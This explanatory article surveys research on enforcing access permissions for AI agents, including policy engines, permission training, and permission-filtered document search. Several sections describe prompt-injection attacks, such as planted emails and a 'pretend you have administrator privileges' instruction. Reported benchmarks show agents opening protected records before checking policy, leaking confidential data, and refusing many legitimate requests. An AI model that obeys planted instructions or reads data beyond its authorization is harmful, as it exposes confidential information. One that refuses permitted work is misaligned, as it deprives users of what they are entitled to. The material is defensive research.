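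An ordinary program can check a long list without missing items. To score their models, both research groups wrote software that extracts the columns from a reference query and compares them with the role's permissions. That software consistently makes the same kind of decision the groups asked the models to make. Both groups recommend combining models with deterministic enforcement.

### Newer models on longer tasks

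Models have improved a great deal since 2025. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested newer ones in November 2026, but on office tasks, so its numbers are not comparable with the database results. Each task has two versions with the same request. In one example, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient, and company policy allows the agent to open the recipient's bank record only if a verification has succeeded. The verification has succeeded in one version and failed in the other. The agent can open the record in both, because nothing outside the model blocks it. To pass, the agent has to complete the payment where it is authorized and avoid every forbidden read and action where it is not.

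The best model, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the 100 tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%. Neon never carried out a forbidden action, but on the 42 tasks that restricted reading, it opened protected records in 82% of the unauthorized versions, often while it was still looking up the policy. It then correctly refused to go further, but the data was already in its context. Astra opened protected records in only 13.5% of those versions, but across all tasks it explicitly refused or put off 32% of legitimate requests. Claude Opus 5.5 read too early about as often as Neon and also refused much legitimate work.

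Zhao and Lin used trial runs to select difficult tasks, so these rates probably overstate how often the models would fail in an ordinary office. Across all 11 model configurations, the agent read something before checking the relevant condition in 78% of violations. In only 9% did it have enough evidence and still decide wrongly. A filter on final answers would miss most of these failures.

A second set of tasks, which the researchers fixed before running any model, helps explain why. On the 12 tasks that restricted reading, four models had pass rates between 31% and 86%. When the prompt named the policy and the conditions to check, but not whether those conditions were met, the pass rates were 97% to 100%. The models could apply a rule once they knew it was relevant, but often did not anticipate that opening a record required a check. Naming the right checks in every prompt would therefore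 help a great deal, but someone would have to know in advance which condition governs which record, and software that holds this information can make the check itself.

Models that receive no access rules do not reliably infer them. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks in a commercial simulation of company software. In one task, a customer asks about the status of its account, and the answer is next to a confidential score of how likely the customer is to leave. In 249 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, the model sent sensitive data to someone who should not have received it, and 18 of the 19 models did so at least once. Most of the prompts did not specify who could receive which data, so the result mainly shows the risk of leaving such rules unstated.

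### Training the model on permissions

Training could make permission checks habitual, so that nobody has to name them in each prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, fine-tune a model to write out an access decision before it answers. Users, documents and tools all carry permission labels, which the surrounding software puts into the context. The model first writes which labels the request requires, then which ones the user holds, and then whether they match. If $X$ is the input, $T$ the written decision and $Y$ the answer, the probability that the model produces both is

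$$\pi(Y,T \mid X) = \pi(T \mid X)\,\pi(Y \mid X,T),$$

so the answer depends on the decision the model has just written. The training data includes users with the right labels, users with the wrong ones and members of the public with none. The correct output for the last two groups is a refusal.

Li and colleagues report that three small open models trained this way refused almost every unauthorized request. In tests with hazardous scientific questions, users with the wrong label got an answer at most 0.27% of the time, even when they used known tricks for bypassing a model's restrictions. The smallest model was less reliable with members of the public, who succeeded in 4% to 9% of cases in most tests. To test whether the written decision affects the model's response, the researchers inserted a false "mismatch" into requests the model would otherwise have answered, and refusals rose from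 0% to 100%.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, leave the model's own parameters unchanged and alter its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They compared these numbers for the same request with and without a statement of the user's permissions. Most of the difference lay along a few directions: in one model, 13 dimensions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of it. Permit learns a matrix $R$ that picks out a small set of such directions and a transformation $\psi_k$ for each permission level $k$. As the model generates its answer, Permit replaces the activation $h$ with

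$$h + \alpha R^{\top}\big(\psi_k(Rh) - Rh\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If $\alpha$ is too small, restricted information still gets through, and if it is too large, permitted information disappears as well.

Sun and colleagues tested this on medical-system documents containing fields that the user was not allowed to see. With no rules, two models disclosed restricted information in about 97% of cases. Rules in the prompt reduced this to 9% for one model and 42% for the other. The better version of Permit reduced it to 0% and 2.5%, with little loss of permitted information. When the researchers added instructions such as "pretend you have administrator privileges", the first model disclosed restricted information in 1% of cases with Permit and 14% with rules in the prompt.

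Both groups argue that external filters are not enough. Li and colleagues consider them too rigid for systems in which users, documents and tools keep changing. Sun and colleagues point out that conventional access control decides what reaches the model but not what the model does with it, so an answer can reveal combined or inferred information that the user should not learn. Fei and Yang's benchmark does not measure such indirect leakage, but they give an example of it. Someone who may see hourly wages and hours worked can calculate a salary, even if the salary column is forbidden. A filter that checks each column separately will allow both reads.

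This is a real weakness of filters, but the reported tests do not show that trained models overcome it. Permit mainly measures whether restricted facts appear in an answer, which is direct disclosure. When the forbidden data is a labeled document or a separate field, it is simpler to withhold it from the model. In Chain-of-Authorization's document tests, for example, the software already has the user's and the document's labels, so it could compare them and withhold the document. Training a model to follow access rules has a clearer advantage for knowledge the model absorbed during its original training, because no gate at retrieval can remove that knowledge.

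Training a model to follow access rules also transfers poorly to unfamiliar databases. Fei and Yang fine-tuned two open models on Spider. One model's violations on Spider fell from 50% to 6%, but it began wrongly refusing permitted questions in 20% of all cases. On LiveSQLBench, the other model answered 3.5% of permitted questions correctly, down from 10.5% before training. Fei and Yang conclude that the models had learned to refuse more often rather than to apply the rules.

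### When someone searches for the errors

A failure rate of 0.14%, or one question out of 732 in Chain-of-Authorization's test, may be acceptable for ordinary users. But the researchers measured that rate on questions they chose, and an attacker chooses different ones. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes another method of steering a model's activations, assumes an attacker with few permissions who can send and adapt unlimited requests. Even a small chance of error adds up over many rewordings. If the model instead fails consistently on a few wordings, the attacker needs to find only one of them.

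Li and colleagues tested an automated attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure, and it succeeded in less than 1% of cases. That is good evidence that this particular attack rarely works, but a better one could succeed more often. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Permit also has no formal guarantee, and they describe it as a way to strengthen existing access control, not replace it.

*LLMAC* suggests that deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word, would make decisions consistent. The model does then give the same answer to the same input, but an attacker who rewords the request may get a different decision. A gate whose decisions don't depend on the wording does not have this weakness.

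*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compares the two kinds of control for tool calls. Even when the prompt listed the tools that the agent was allowed to use and prohibited all others, up to 37% of adversarial attempts got through. More elaborate prompts might have done better. The paper's alternative is a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that enforces the list. Its protection does not depend on how often the model makes mistakes, but the proxy would fail if someone stole the key that signs users' credentials, or if the agent could pass the job to a helper with broader permissions.

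Enforcement outside the model need not make answers less accurate. In a small experiment, *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) ran the same 21 synthetic questions through two agents. One turned each question into a query and executed it, which led to seven unauthorized disclosures. The other added a policy gate and checks on the query, and made none. The two agents were equally accurate on the questions they both answered. Because the first agent made no attempt to follow access rules, the experiment measures the effect of adding the checks but doesn't compare them with a well-trained model.

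### What the model is still useful for

An access check can block a forbidden query, but it can't suggest what to ask instead. Fei and Yang describe a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most revenue per employee. The analyst may read the sales table but not the employees' departments, so the database rejects the query. No data leaks, but the analyst gets only an error. A model given the policy could explain that it can't break the figures down by department, then suggest a comparison the sales table supports.

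Software can also restrict what the model writes as it writes it. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a program that tracks which part of a query the model is writing and removes forbidden columns from its choices for the next word. The policy can depend on how the query uses a column. For example, a company could let the analyst average salaries but not list them. The program restricts only queries that the model writes through it, so the database still needs its own check.

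A model with better judgment is still useful when the database enforces every access rule. If the model cannot see salaries and ranks departments by job grade instead, the database will run the query because every column in it is permitted. Only the model can tell the analyst that the ranking does not answer the question. To do that, it needs the salary column's name, which is a reason to show it the full schema. But column names can also be sensitive. For example, a column called "redundancy_2026" would reveal the board's plan to anyone who saw the name.

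Explaining a refusal carries a similar risk. Under the scoring rules Sadon and colleagues use, a model may decline to share a confidential fact, but it makes a false claim if it denies that the fact exists. An agent that cannot open the board's papers should therefore not tell the analyst that there are none. It also should not tell her that she lacks permission to read "Redundancy plan, final draft", because the title reveals the plan. The gate can prevent this second mistake by omitting the title from the refusal it sends to the model, which can then say only that some material was unavailable.

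## How is a read allowed or refused outside the model?

A check outside the model applies written rules to facts about the user, the data and the situation. Many applications contain such checks in their own code. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) shows the problems with this, using an imaginary to-do list application. The application's code refuses a request if the user is not an administrator, not the list's owner, and not among its readers or editors. A programmer who leaves out one "not" can give strangers access to the list. An auditor has to read the program to find out who has access, and changing a rule means changing the code.

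Cedar is an open-source language for writing the rules separately. Amazon Web Services uses it in its own products. Cedar's engine is the decision point, and the application enforces its decisions. Other engines, such as Cerbos, work similarly.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the analyst's agent tries to open a document while preparing the cost report. The request to Cedar has four parts: the principal (the analyst), the action (reading), the resource (the document) and the context (circumstances such as the time or network address). The software around the model should fill in the principal from the analyst's login, so that the model supplies only the document's identifier.

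Two rules cover the document index:

```
// Policy 1: budget analysts may read budgets and supplier
// contracts of the departments assigned to them.
permit(
  principal in Team::"budget-analysts",
  action == Action::"ReadDocument",
  resource)
when {
  ["budget", "supplier contract"].contains(resource.kind) &&
  principal.departments.contains(resource.department)
};

// Policy 2: nobody outside the board may read board papers.
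forbid(
  principal,
  action == Action::"ReadDocument",
  resource)
when { resource.label == "board" }
unless { principal in Team::"board" };
```

The parentheses specify which requests a rule covers, and the `when` and `unless` clauses add conditions. To evaluate these conditions, Cedar needs the analyst's teams and departments, perhaps from the personnel system, and the document's kind, department and label. The application supplies these facts, and Cedar uses them without checking them, even if the personnel records are out of date.

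The agent requests an ordinary logistics budget and the board's estimate of redundancy payments in logistics, which someone also filed as a budget.

| | Logistics budget | Redundancy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and department | budget, logistics | budget, logistics |
| Label | internal | board |
| Policy 1 (permit) | matches | matches |
| Policy 2 (forbid) | does not match | matches |
| Answer | allow | deny |

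Cedar returns its decision with diagnostics on how it was reached. The document service, which is the enforcement point, then sends the agent the budget and refuses the request for the estimate. The service should record the request, the decision, the rules that determined it and the policy version in force. Without the version, an auditor reading the log after a rule change could not tell whether a read was permitted when it happened.

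### Why refusal is the default and prohibitions win

If the agent asks for an engineering supplier contract, neither rule matches, because engineering is not one of the analyst's departments and the contract is not a board paper. Cedar refuses the request because no rule permits it. For a request $q$, the full decision rule is

$$\text{allow}(q) \iff \big(\exists\, p \in \text{Permits}: p(q)\big) \wedge \neg\big(\exists\, f \in \text{Forbids}: f(q)\big).$$

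The first part makes refusal the default, which suits agents because nobody can list their reads in advance. If the policy's writers forget a data store, an attempt to read it produces an error, and someone whose work has stalled will probably report it. If access were the default, the forgotten store would be open, and perhaps nobody would notice.

The second part lets a prohibition override any number of permissions. In a large company, different people write the rules. The board's secretary can write Policy 2 once, without checking the permissions other departments have written or will write, because adding a `permit` rule can never open the board's papers to outsiders. Adding a `forbid` rule never grants anyone access, and the order in which the engine evaluates the rules makes no difference.

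The drawback is that any exception has to go into the prohibition itself. If an outside lawyer needs one board paper, a new permission will have no effect until someone adds the lawyer to the `unless` clause of Policy 2. A carelessly written prohibition can also lock out many people at once.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

Policy 1 combines two kinds of rule, since membership of the budget analysts' team works like a role and the document's kind and department are attributes. Neither roles nor attributes describe sharing naturally. When a manager shares a mailbox folder with two colleagues, their access depends on their connection to that folder rather than on their job titles.

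Relationship-based access control stores such connections as a graph and derives permissions from them. Its best-known example is Zanzibar, the internal system that Google uses to decide who can open a shared document or a file in Drive. Maheshwar (2026), in *RAG with Access Control*, explains SpiceDB, an open-source system modeled on the design of Zanzibar that Google published in 2019. Maheshwar works for AuthZed, the company behind SpiceDB. In one of the article's examples, a document has readers and writers, and a single line defines who may read it:

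```
permission can_read = reader + writer
```

Connections can also pass through groups. In the to-do application that Cutler and colleagues describe, a user called Andrew shares a list with the team of interns. Aaron, an intern, can then read the list because his team belongs to the list's group of readers. If he leaves the team, he loses access without anyone editing the list.

| | Example | Question it answers well | Where it is awkward |
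|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Budget analysts may use the document search | What may people in this job do? | Two analysts with different departments |
| Attribute | The row's department is one of the analyst's departments | May this read go ahead under present conditions? | Listing everything one person may read |
| Relationship | The folder's owner shared it with her team | Who can open this item, and through which group? | Conditions such as time of day |

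These approaches can be combined. Cedar supports all of them, and a company could use relationships for shared folders and attributes for salary rows. SpiceDB can also list every document that a user may view. For an attribute-based policy, the obvious way to produce such a list is to test every document, which would be slow for an index of ten million.

### Leaving the document unknown

Partial evaluation avoids testing each document. The engine evaluates the policy with the facts it already has, treating the document as unknown, and produces a condition that describes the permitted documents.

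For the two rules above, the starting point is the following condition on a document $r$, where $u$ is the user:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&u \in \text{analysts} \;\wedge\; \text{kind}(r) \in \{\text{budget}, \text{contract}\} \;\wedge\; \text{dept}(r) \in \text{depts}(u)\\
&\wedge\; \neg\big(\text{label}(r) = \text{board} \wedge u \notin \text{board}\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The engine then simplifies it:

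1. It fills in the analyst as $u$. She is on the analysts' team, so the first test is true and drops out.
2. It replaces $\text{depts}(u)$ with marketing and logistics.
3. She is not on the board, so the test $u \notin \text{board}$ is also true and drops out. The prohibition now depends only on the label.
4. The remaining tests concern the document, so the engine leaves them in place.

The result, called the residual, is

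$$\text{kind}(r) \in \{\text{budget}, \text{contract}\} \;\wedge\; \text{dept}(r) \in \{\text{marketing}, \text{logistics}\} \;\wedge\; \text{label}(r) \neq \text{board}.$$

A program can translate this condition into a database filter:

```
kind IN ('budget', 'supplier contract')
AND department IN ('marketing', 'logistics')
AND label <> 'board'
```

Windley (2026), in *Authorization Before Retrieval*, applies the method to an assistant for financial documents. A junior analyst's innocent question could bring up documents about executive pay or merger plans because their text resembles the question. The application gives Cedar the user and the action "ask a question" but leaves the document unspecified. Cedar returns a residual, which the application compiles into a filter that the search system applies while ranking passages by relevance. Readers can inspect the policy, residual and filter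 in an accompanying notebook, which Windley notes is not production code.

The filter can use only facts stored with each passage, so Windley recommends attaching every attribute that the policy may mention, such as the document's organization, sensitivity label and owning team. If the index does not store departments, the analyst's filter cannot check them.

*Filtering database results with Cerbos query plans* describes a similar function with three possible results: the user may access every item of a type, none of them, or only those that meet a condition. If an employee belongs to none of the permitted teams, the result is "none" whatever the index contains, so the tool can skip the search.

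Cedar's version of the feature, type-aware partial evaluation, was experimental when Windley wrote in January 2026, and Cedar's documentation for version 4.11.1 still listed it as experimental in June. The documentation warns that experimental features can change in any release and that developers use them at their own risk. The underlying idea is less fragile than this implementation, but a company that relies on the feature should test the filter again after every update. Cedar also lets an application check the filter's results by reauthorizing a request once the document is identified.

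### Permission for one purpose

The analyst may need individual salary rows to explain a rise in logistics costs. That doesn't mean she should be able to consult the same rows while deciding which colleague to recommend for promotion. Her identity and the data are the same in both cases, so the rule has to refer to the task:

```
permit(
  principal in Team::"budget-analysts",
  action == Action::"ReadSalaryRow",
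  resource)
when {
  context.task == "cost-report" &&
  principal.departments.contains(resource.department)
};
```

This works only if something other than the model sets `context.task`. The company could have her start the agent from an approved assignment in its project system, and the application could copy the task from there.

The permissions that online services offer are usually too coarse for such rules. Many services use OAuth, a protocol that lets an outside application act on someone's account without learning the password. The user grants the application scopes, such as permission to read mail. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a type of operation, while a task involves particular operations on particular objects. Permission to read mail covers both the finance team's budget folder and the folder about individual employees. The paper argues that finer scopes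 would not solve this, because no fixed list of scopes can express limits that arise from the task.

Software for building agents often leaves the same gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits several frameworks and finds that they control which tools an agent has but do not, by default, authorize each call. An agent with a salary tool can then use it to look up any department. Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which to limit an agent. For the analyst's agent, the limits would determine whether it has the salary tool, whether the current step needs the tool, which department it may ask for, which columns come back, and how much of this access it may pass to a helper agent.

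In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes combining three limits on an agent's access. The user's role sets the maximum, a classifier estimates what the current task needs, and policy rules out dangerous combinations of permissions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read salaries or send email outside the company during a task, but not both. If the classifier errs, the agent could get more access than its task requires, but never more than the user's role allows.

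### Deriving limits from the task

Administrators can write rules for common assignments, but not for every request employees might type. Several systems therefore use software to derive the agent's limits from each request. But that software may also read text from an attacker, who could then influence the limits as well as the agent.

Conseca, a Google prototype described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), keeps untrusted text away from the separate language model that writes its policies. That model receives only the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and context the developer has chosen to trust. It writes a policy for the task, which ordinary software enforces. In the paper's example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line,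 and forbids it to delete anything. Each rule comes with a written reason that a person can review.

Tsai and Bagdasarian compared this with fixed policies on 20 file and email tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0 |

They also planted an email that asked the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca's policy blocked forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

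That exception shows a limit of the approach. If the user says "do what my manager's email asks", a policy writer that cannot read the email has to guess which actions the email will require. Likewise, a policy written from the analyst's original request might leave out the mailbox, which her agent needed only later. Trusting more context would make the policy more accurate but give attackers more ways to influence it, since even an email address can contain planted instructions.

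Progent takes a different approach by letting the policy change during the task. In the version of May 2026, Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write an initial policy from the user's request and propose changes as results come in. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. Let $C(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A solver, which is a program that decides logical questions exactly, checks whether a proposed policy $P'$ satisfies

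$$C(P') \subseteq C(P).$$

Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow the agent's permissions. Any other change requires approval, even if it removes some permissions and adds just one.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. Reading those messages and posting to Slack both require new permissions, which someone has to approve. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent automatically restricts posting to that name. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the instruction fools the model that proposes policies, the solver will detect that sending email is a new permission.

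On AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers had it approve every expansion of the policy automatically. The rate was 2.5% with the initial policy alone, and zero with human review of the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so reviewers would have had few to approve.

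These results are stronger evidence about preventing harmful actions than about restricting reads. In the AgentDojo tests, a general policy allowed common read-only tools that the researchers considered non-sensitive for every task. Progent applies the general policy first, so a policy written for one task could not withdraw that access. For the analyst's agent, the company would have to keep the salary table and the mailbox off any list of reads that are always allowed.

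*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen restrictions when a tool returns an attacker's text. The solver's check prevents this from happening unnoticed, but someone still has to refuse the expansion. Updates that narrow the policy can also go wrong. For example, the approved policy might allow messages to any Slack user, and a planted text might give the attacker's name as the user's own. Restricting messages to that name counts as narrowing, so it passes the solver's check, which establishes only that the new policy allows no additional calls.

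Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence from authority. A trusted directory can supply the address of a recipient the user has already approved, but an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in someone else does not authorize the agent to add that person. The analyst's agent can learn from a memo which month's overtime to look up, but the memo cannot give it access to the personnel folder. Restricting a source to yes-or-no answers does not remove the need to check its authority, because a single "yes" from the wrong source could approve a disclosure.

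### Choosing a plan that fits the permissions

MiniScope calculates permissions from the agent's plan. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, have the agent submit the tool calls it intends to make. If $T$ is the set of those calls and $M(s)$ the set that scope $s$ allows, the system needs a set of scopes $F$ such that

$$T \subseteq \bigcup_{s \in F} M(s).$$

An optimization program searches the sets that satisfy this for the least sensitive one, rating a scope as more sensitive if it supports more tools. The user approves any new permissions. MiniScope keeps the account credentials away from the agent and checks every call.

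Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When they asked language models to choose the smallest permissions instead, commercial models found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. But it can be no more precise than the scopes it works with, so if the analyst approves a scope for reading mail, MiniScope will not stop additional reads covered by that scope.

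There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analyzed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of the tasks generated from Microsoft's table and 3% of those based on groups of related Google operations, several sets of permissions were sufficient, none could be reduced further, and each allowed something the others did not. For example, an agent that needs to read the description of a project in Google's BigQuery database could receive either of two permissions:

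| | BigQuery permission | Read-only cloud permission |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Can change BigQuery data | yes | no |

The BigQuery permission exposes fewer services, while the other prevents changes. A company might prefer the first if it worries about leaks, or the second if it worries about damage. When a program always returns one answer, whoever approves the request doesn't see that choice, so Xu recommends showing them the alternatives. Xu's tasks come from the structure of the tables, not from records of real agents, so the rates in practice could differ.

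Even a perfect calculation starts from a plan, and another plan might need less access. In a November 2026 survey, Zhou and Zhang propose comparing plans before assigning permissions. Let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the plans that achieve goal $g$ with at least quality $q$, $A(\pi)$ the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and $G$ the permissions already granted. The agent should look for

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G.$$

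Suppose the analyst's grant covers department totals and the budget folder, but not individual salaries. The agent could plan to read every salary row in logistics and add up the overtime, or to read the monthly totals and look for an explanation in the budget folder. If both plans produce an adequate report, only the second satisfies the condition. MiniScope does not compare them, because it starts from whichever plan the agent submits.

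If several plans qualify, Zhou and Zhang suggest weighing how much data each one exposes, its cost and the effort it requires from the user. If none qualifies, the agent can ask for a specific additional permission, offer a more limited report or ask the user to clarify the goal. The agent may have to read something before it can tell which plans are feasible, so they also suggest authorizing a limited exploration first, then deciding on further access.

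An agent can search for such a plan more efficiently if it knows the limits. *Beyond Denial* (2026), another of Windley's articles, uses partial evaluation to provide them. The agent queries Cedar for the conditions under which a type of action is allowed, then plans within those conditions instead of proposing actions until one is allowed. The gate still checks each action, so a mistaken plan gives the agent no extra access. The company should check what the conditions reveal, though, since the name of a label can be as sensitive as the name of a column.

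### Who writes the rules, and who tests them?

People who understand a rule often can't program it. A finance manager knows which analysts cover logistics and a lawyer knows which records need protection, but a developer knows how to write the condition. Windley recommends using language models to help write and review policies, as long as people remain responsible for what the policies are meant to achieve. For example, a model can draft Policy 1 from a manager's sentence, but a person has to confirm that "supplier contracts" includes expired ones.

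Generated policies can easily contain small mistakes. Conseca's example policy for Alice uses a pattern that accepts any sender whose name contains "alice", including "malice". Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language for conditions because such patterns are hard to get right. People make mistakes too. The text of Maheshwar's tutorial describes withdrawing a user's access to document 456, but the code withdraws access to document 123, so a reviewer who read only the description would have approved the wrong change.

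Missing data can disable a prohibition. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that if a policy causes an error during evaluation, Cedar ignores that policy. Suppose a board paper filed as a logistics budget has no label. Policy 2 causes an error when it tries to read the label, so Cedar ignores it, and Policy 1 lets the analyst read the paper. Adding the condition `resource has label` to Policy 1 fixes this, because an unlabeled document then matches no permission.

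Cerbos used to handle errors similarly. If an unknown field made a condition fail, for example, the engine logged the error and treated the rule as not matching. In August 2026, *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0* (Olivier, 2026) announced a strict mode that turns such errors into refusals. Strict mode is safer for confidential data, but one misspelled field name could stop legitimate work across a department.

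Cedar's validator can find many of these errors before a policy is put into use. It compares each rule with a schema that lists the types of data and their attributes, and rejects a rule that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. But if the schema wrongly declares that every document has a label, Policy 2 will pass validation and then fail on a document without a label.

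Other mistakes produce valid rules with the wrong effect. Cutler and colleagues give an example from the to-do application. The original rules let all users create lists and see the lists they own, except that interns may not create any. A revision merges the permission and the prohibition into one rule, which also stops interns from seeing their own lists. Cedar's analysis tool translates both versions into logic and searches for a request on which they differ. Here it finds an intern's request to see his own list, which only the original rules allow. In tests on example applications, such checks took 75 milliseconds on average, fast enough to run whenever someone edits a policy. Amazon has since released Cedar Analysis, an open-source toolkit for checking what policies allow.

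This kind of analysis can prove that two policies are equivalent or find a case where they differ, but it can't determine which version the company wanted. For that, the company needs a list of requests with the answers it expects. The analyst's list would include a logistics budget she may read, an engineering contract she may not, a board paper filed as a budget, and a document with no label. Someone from finance should choose the answers, because a developer who misunderstood the rule would probably repeat the mistake in the tests.

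## How can document search return only what the user may read?

Evaluating the policy can produce a filter describing which documents the analyst may read. The filter then has to work inside a search system that ranks text by relevance, regardless of who is asking.

To prepare documents for search, software divides each one into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The software stores the vectors in an index. When the agent searches for "department costs 2026", the same model converts the query into a vector, and the system returns the chunks with the nearest vectors, often five or ten.

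Closeness has nothing to do with permission. The board's estimate of redundancy payments in logistics is about department costs, so its vector may lie nearer to the query than the budget the analyst is allowed to read. Keyword search has the same weakness because it ranks documents by matching words. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the gap between relevance and authorization. They require a search for query $q$ by user $u$ to return only

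$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \;\wedge\; P(u,d) = \text{permit}\},$$

where $D$ is the set of indexed documents, $\theta$ is a relevance threshold and $P$ is the access policy.

The search filter can use only what the index stores, so the indexing software has to copy each document's owner, department and confidentiality label to every chunk of its text. If a budget has a confidential annex, someone has to label the annex separately or apply the stricter label to the whole file.

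### The OGX experiments

OGX is an open-source server that runs models, document search and tools for agents. Arceo and Narsing tested its access control with three synthetic tenants (groups that share a system but should not see each other's data). The finance, engineering and legal tenants each had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, or a page, and some of their topics overlapped.

For each configuration, the researchers ran 300 queries in which users searched for their own tenant's documents. They also ran 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user searching for engineering documents, and 90 prompt injection probes. The injection probes tried to override instructions, impersonate another role, exploit supposed debugging features or manipulate the context. A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one chunk the user was not allowed to see.

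OGX's gate first checks whether the user may search a given document store, then filters the chunks the search returns. The researchers switched the gate on and off, and ran the agent's loop on either the user's side (the client) or the server.

| | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, loop on the client | 98–100% | 72 of 90 |
| No gate, loop on the server | 98–100% | 56 of 90 |
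| Gate, either location | 0 | 0 |

The high rates without a gate are unsurprising, because the finance user asked for engineering documents, the index held 100 of them, and nothing blocked the search. The result shows that relevance ranking offers no protection, but it doesn't measure how often an honest employee would come across another department's files. In a separate test, artificial vectors made the tenants' documents nearly indistinguishable by topic, and 52% of ungated queries leaked.

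The gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Confirming the user's identity took about 14 milliseconds, looking up the tenant's store took about 5, and evaluating the policy took less than one. Calls to the model over the internet took three to seven seconds.

Moving the agent's loop to the server slowed requests much more, adding about three seconds to each. The gate blocked every probe whether the loop ran on the client or the server, but a loop on the client is secure only if the client calls the gated search, and someone who has tampered with the client can make it call an ungated one. When the loop runs on the server, the user decides what to ask but cannot change how the search runs.

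Arceo and Narsing's guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The login system assigns each user to the correct tenant.
2. Each document receives the correct owner when it enters the system, and nobody can change that owner afterward.
3. The model may leak anything in its context, so the system must separate tenants' data before building the context.
4. The vector database applies the filters it receives correctly.

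If these assumptions hold and every search goes through the gate, the design guarantees zero leakage. The gate compares the user's tenant with the chunk's owner, both assumed correct, and removes every chunk that doesn't match before the model receives anything. The query's wording doesn't affect this check, which is why the injection probes also failed.

The probes therefore tested whether the software implements the design correctly, but not all the assumptions behind the design. The researchers used a mock login that mapped each access token to a tenant, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors in a real company's identity system. If someone uploads an engineering document under finance's account, the gate will let finance read it. The guarantee also doesn't cover a compromised server, insiders who run the infrastructure, or anything the model learned during its original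 training.

Both researchers help build OGX, according to the author list in *OGX* (Arceo, Han and colleagues, 2026), so an independent test would be useful, although anyone can check whether the argument follows from its assumptions. The experiment also made the problem easier than it is inside most companies, because each document permanently belonged to one tenant. A company's finance folder may have dozens of readers who change every month.

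### Filtering before or after the search

Most search systems return a fixed number of results, not everything above a relevance threshold. This makes the order of the two tests important. Let $A_u$ be the chunks that user $u$ may read, and let $\text{top}_k(q, S)$ be the $k$ chunks in a set $S$ that are most relevant to $q$. Pre-filtering restricts the search to permitted chunks from the start and returns

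$$\text{top}_k(q, A_u).$$

Post-filtering searches everything and then discards what the user may not read, which leaves

$$\text{top}_k(q, D) \cap A_u.$$

Filtering by permission either before or after the search keeps forbidden chunks out of what the user receives. But if filtering happens after the search, forbidden chunks can take up places in the search results before the filter removes them, so the user gets fewer results or none.

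Suppose an employee may read 500 of the 50,000 chunks in an index, or 1%, and wants the five best results. The system fetches 25 chunks to leave a margin, then removes those the employee may not read. If permission and relevance are independent, the 25 contain $25 \times 0.01 = 0.25$ readable chunks on average. The chance that they contain none is $0.99^{25}$, so about 78% of searches return nothing.

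To expect five readable chunks, the system has to fetch $5 / 0.01 = 500$. Even then, it will find fewer than five in about 44% of searches, and it would need to fetch roughly 900 to find at least five in 95% of them. These figures assume that whether the user may read a chunk is independent of how well it matches the query, which is rarely exactly true. An employee who mostly asks about her own department will get more readable chunks than these figures predict, and one whose questions resemble another department's files will get fewer.

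Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with sqlite-vec, a small database that could not apply their filter during the search, so the system fetched five times as many chunks as it needed. Recall here is the share of the five best permitted results that the search returns.

| Chunks in the index | Recall | Time added by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.74 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.79 ms |
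| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.00 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 2.95 ms |

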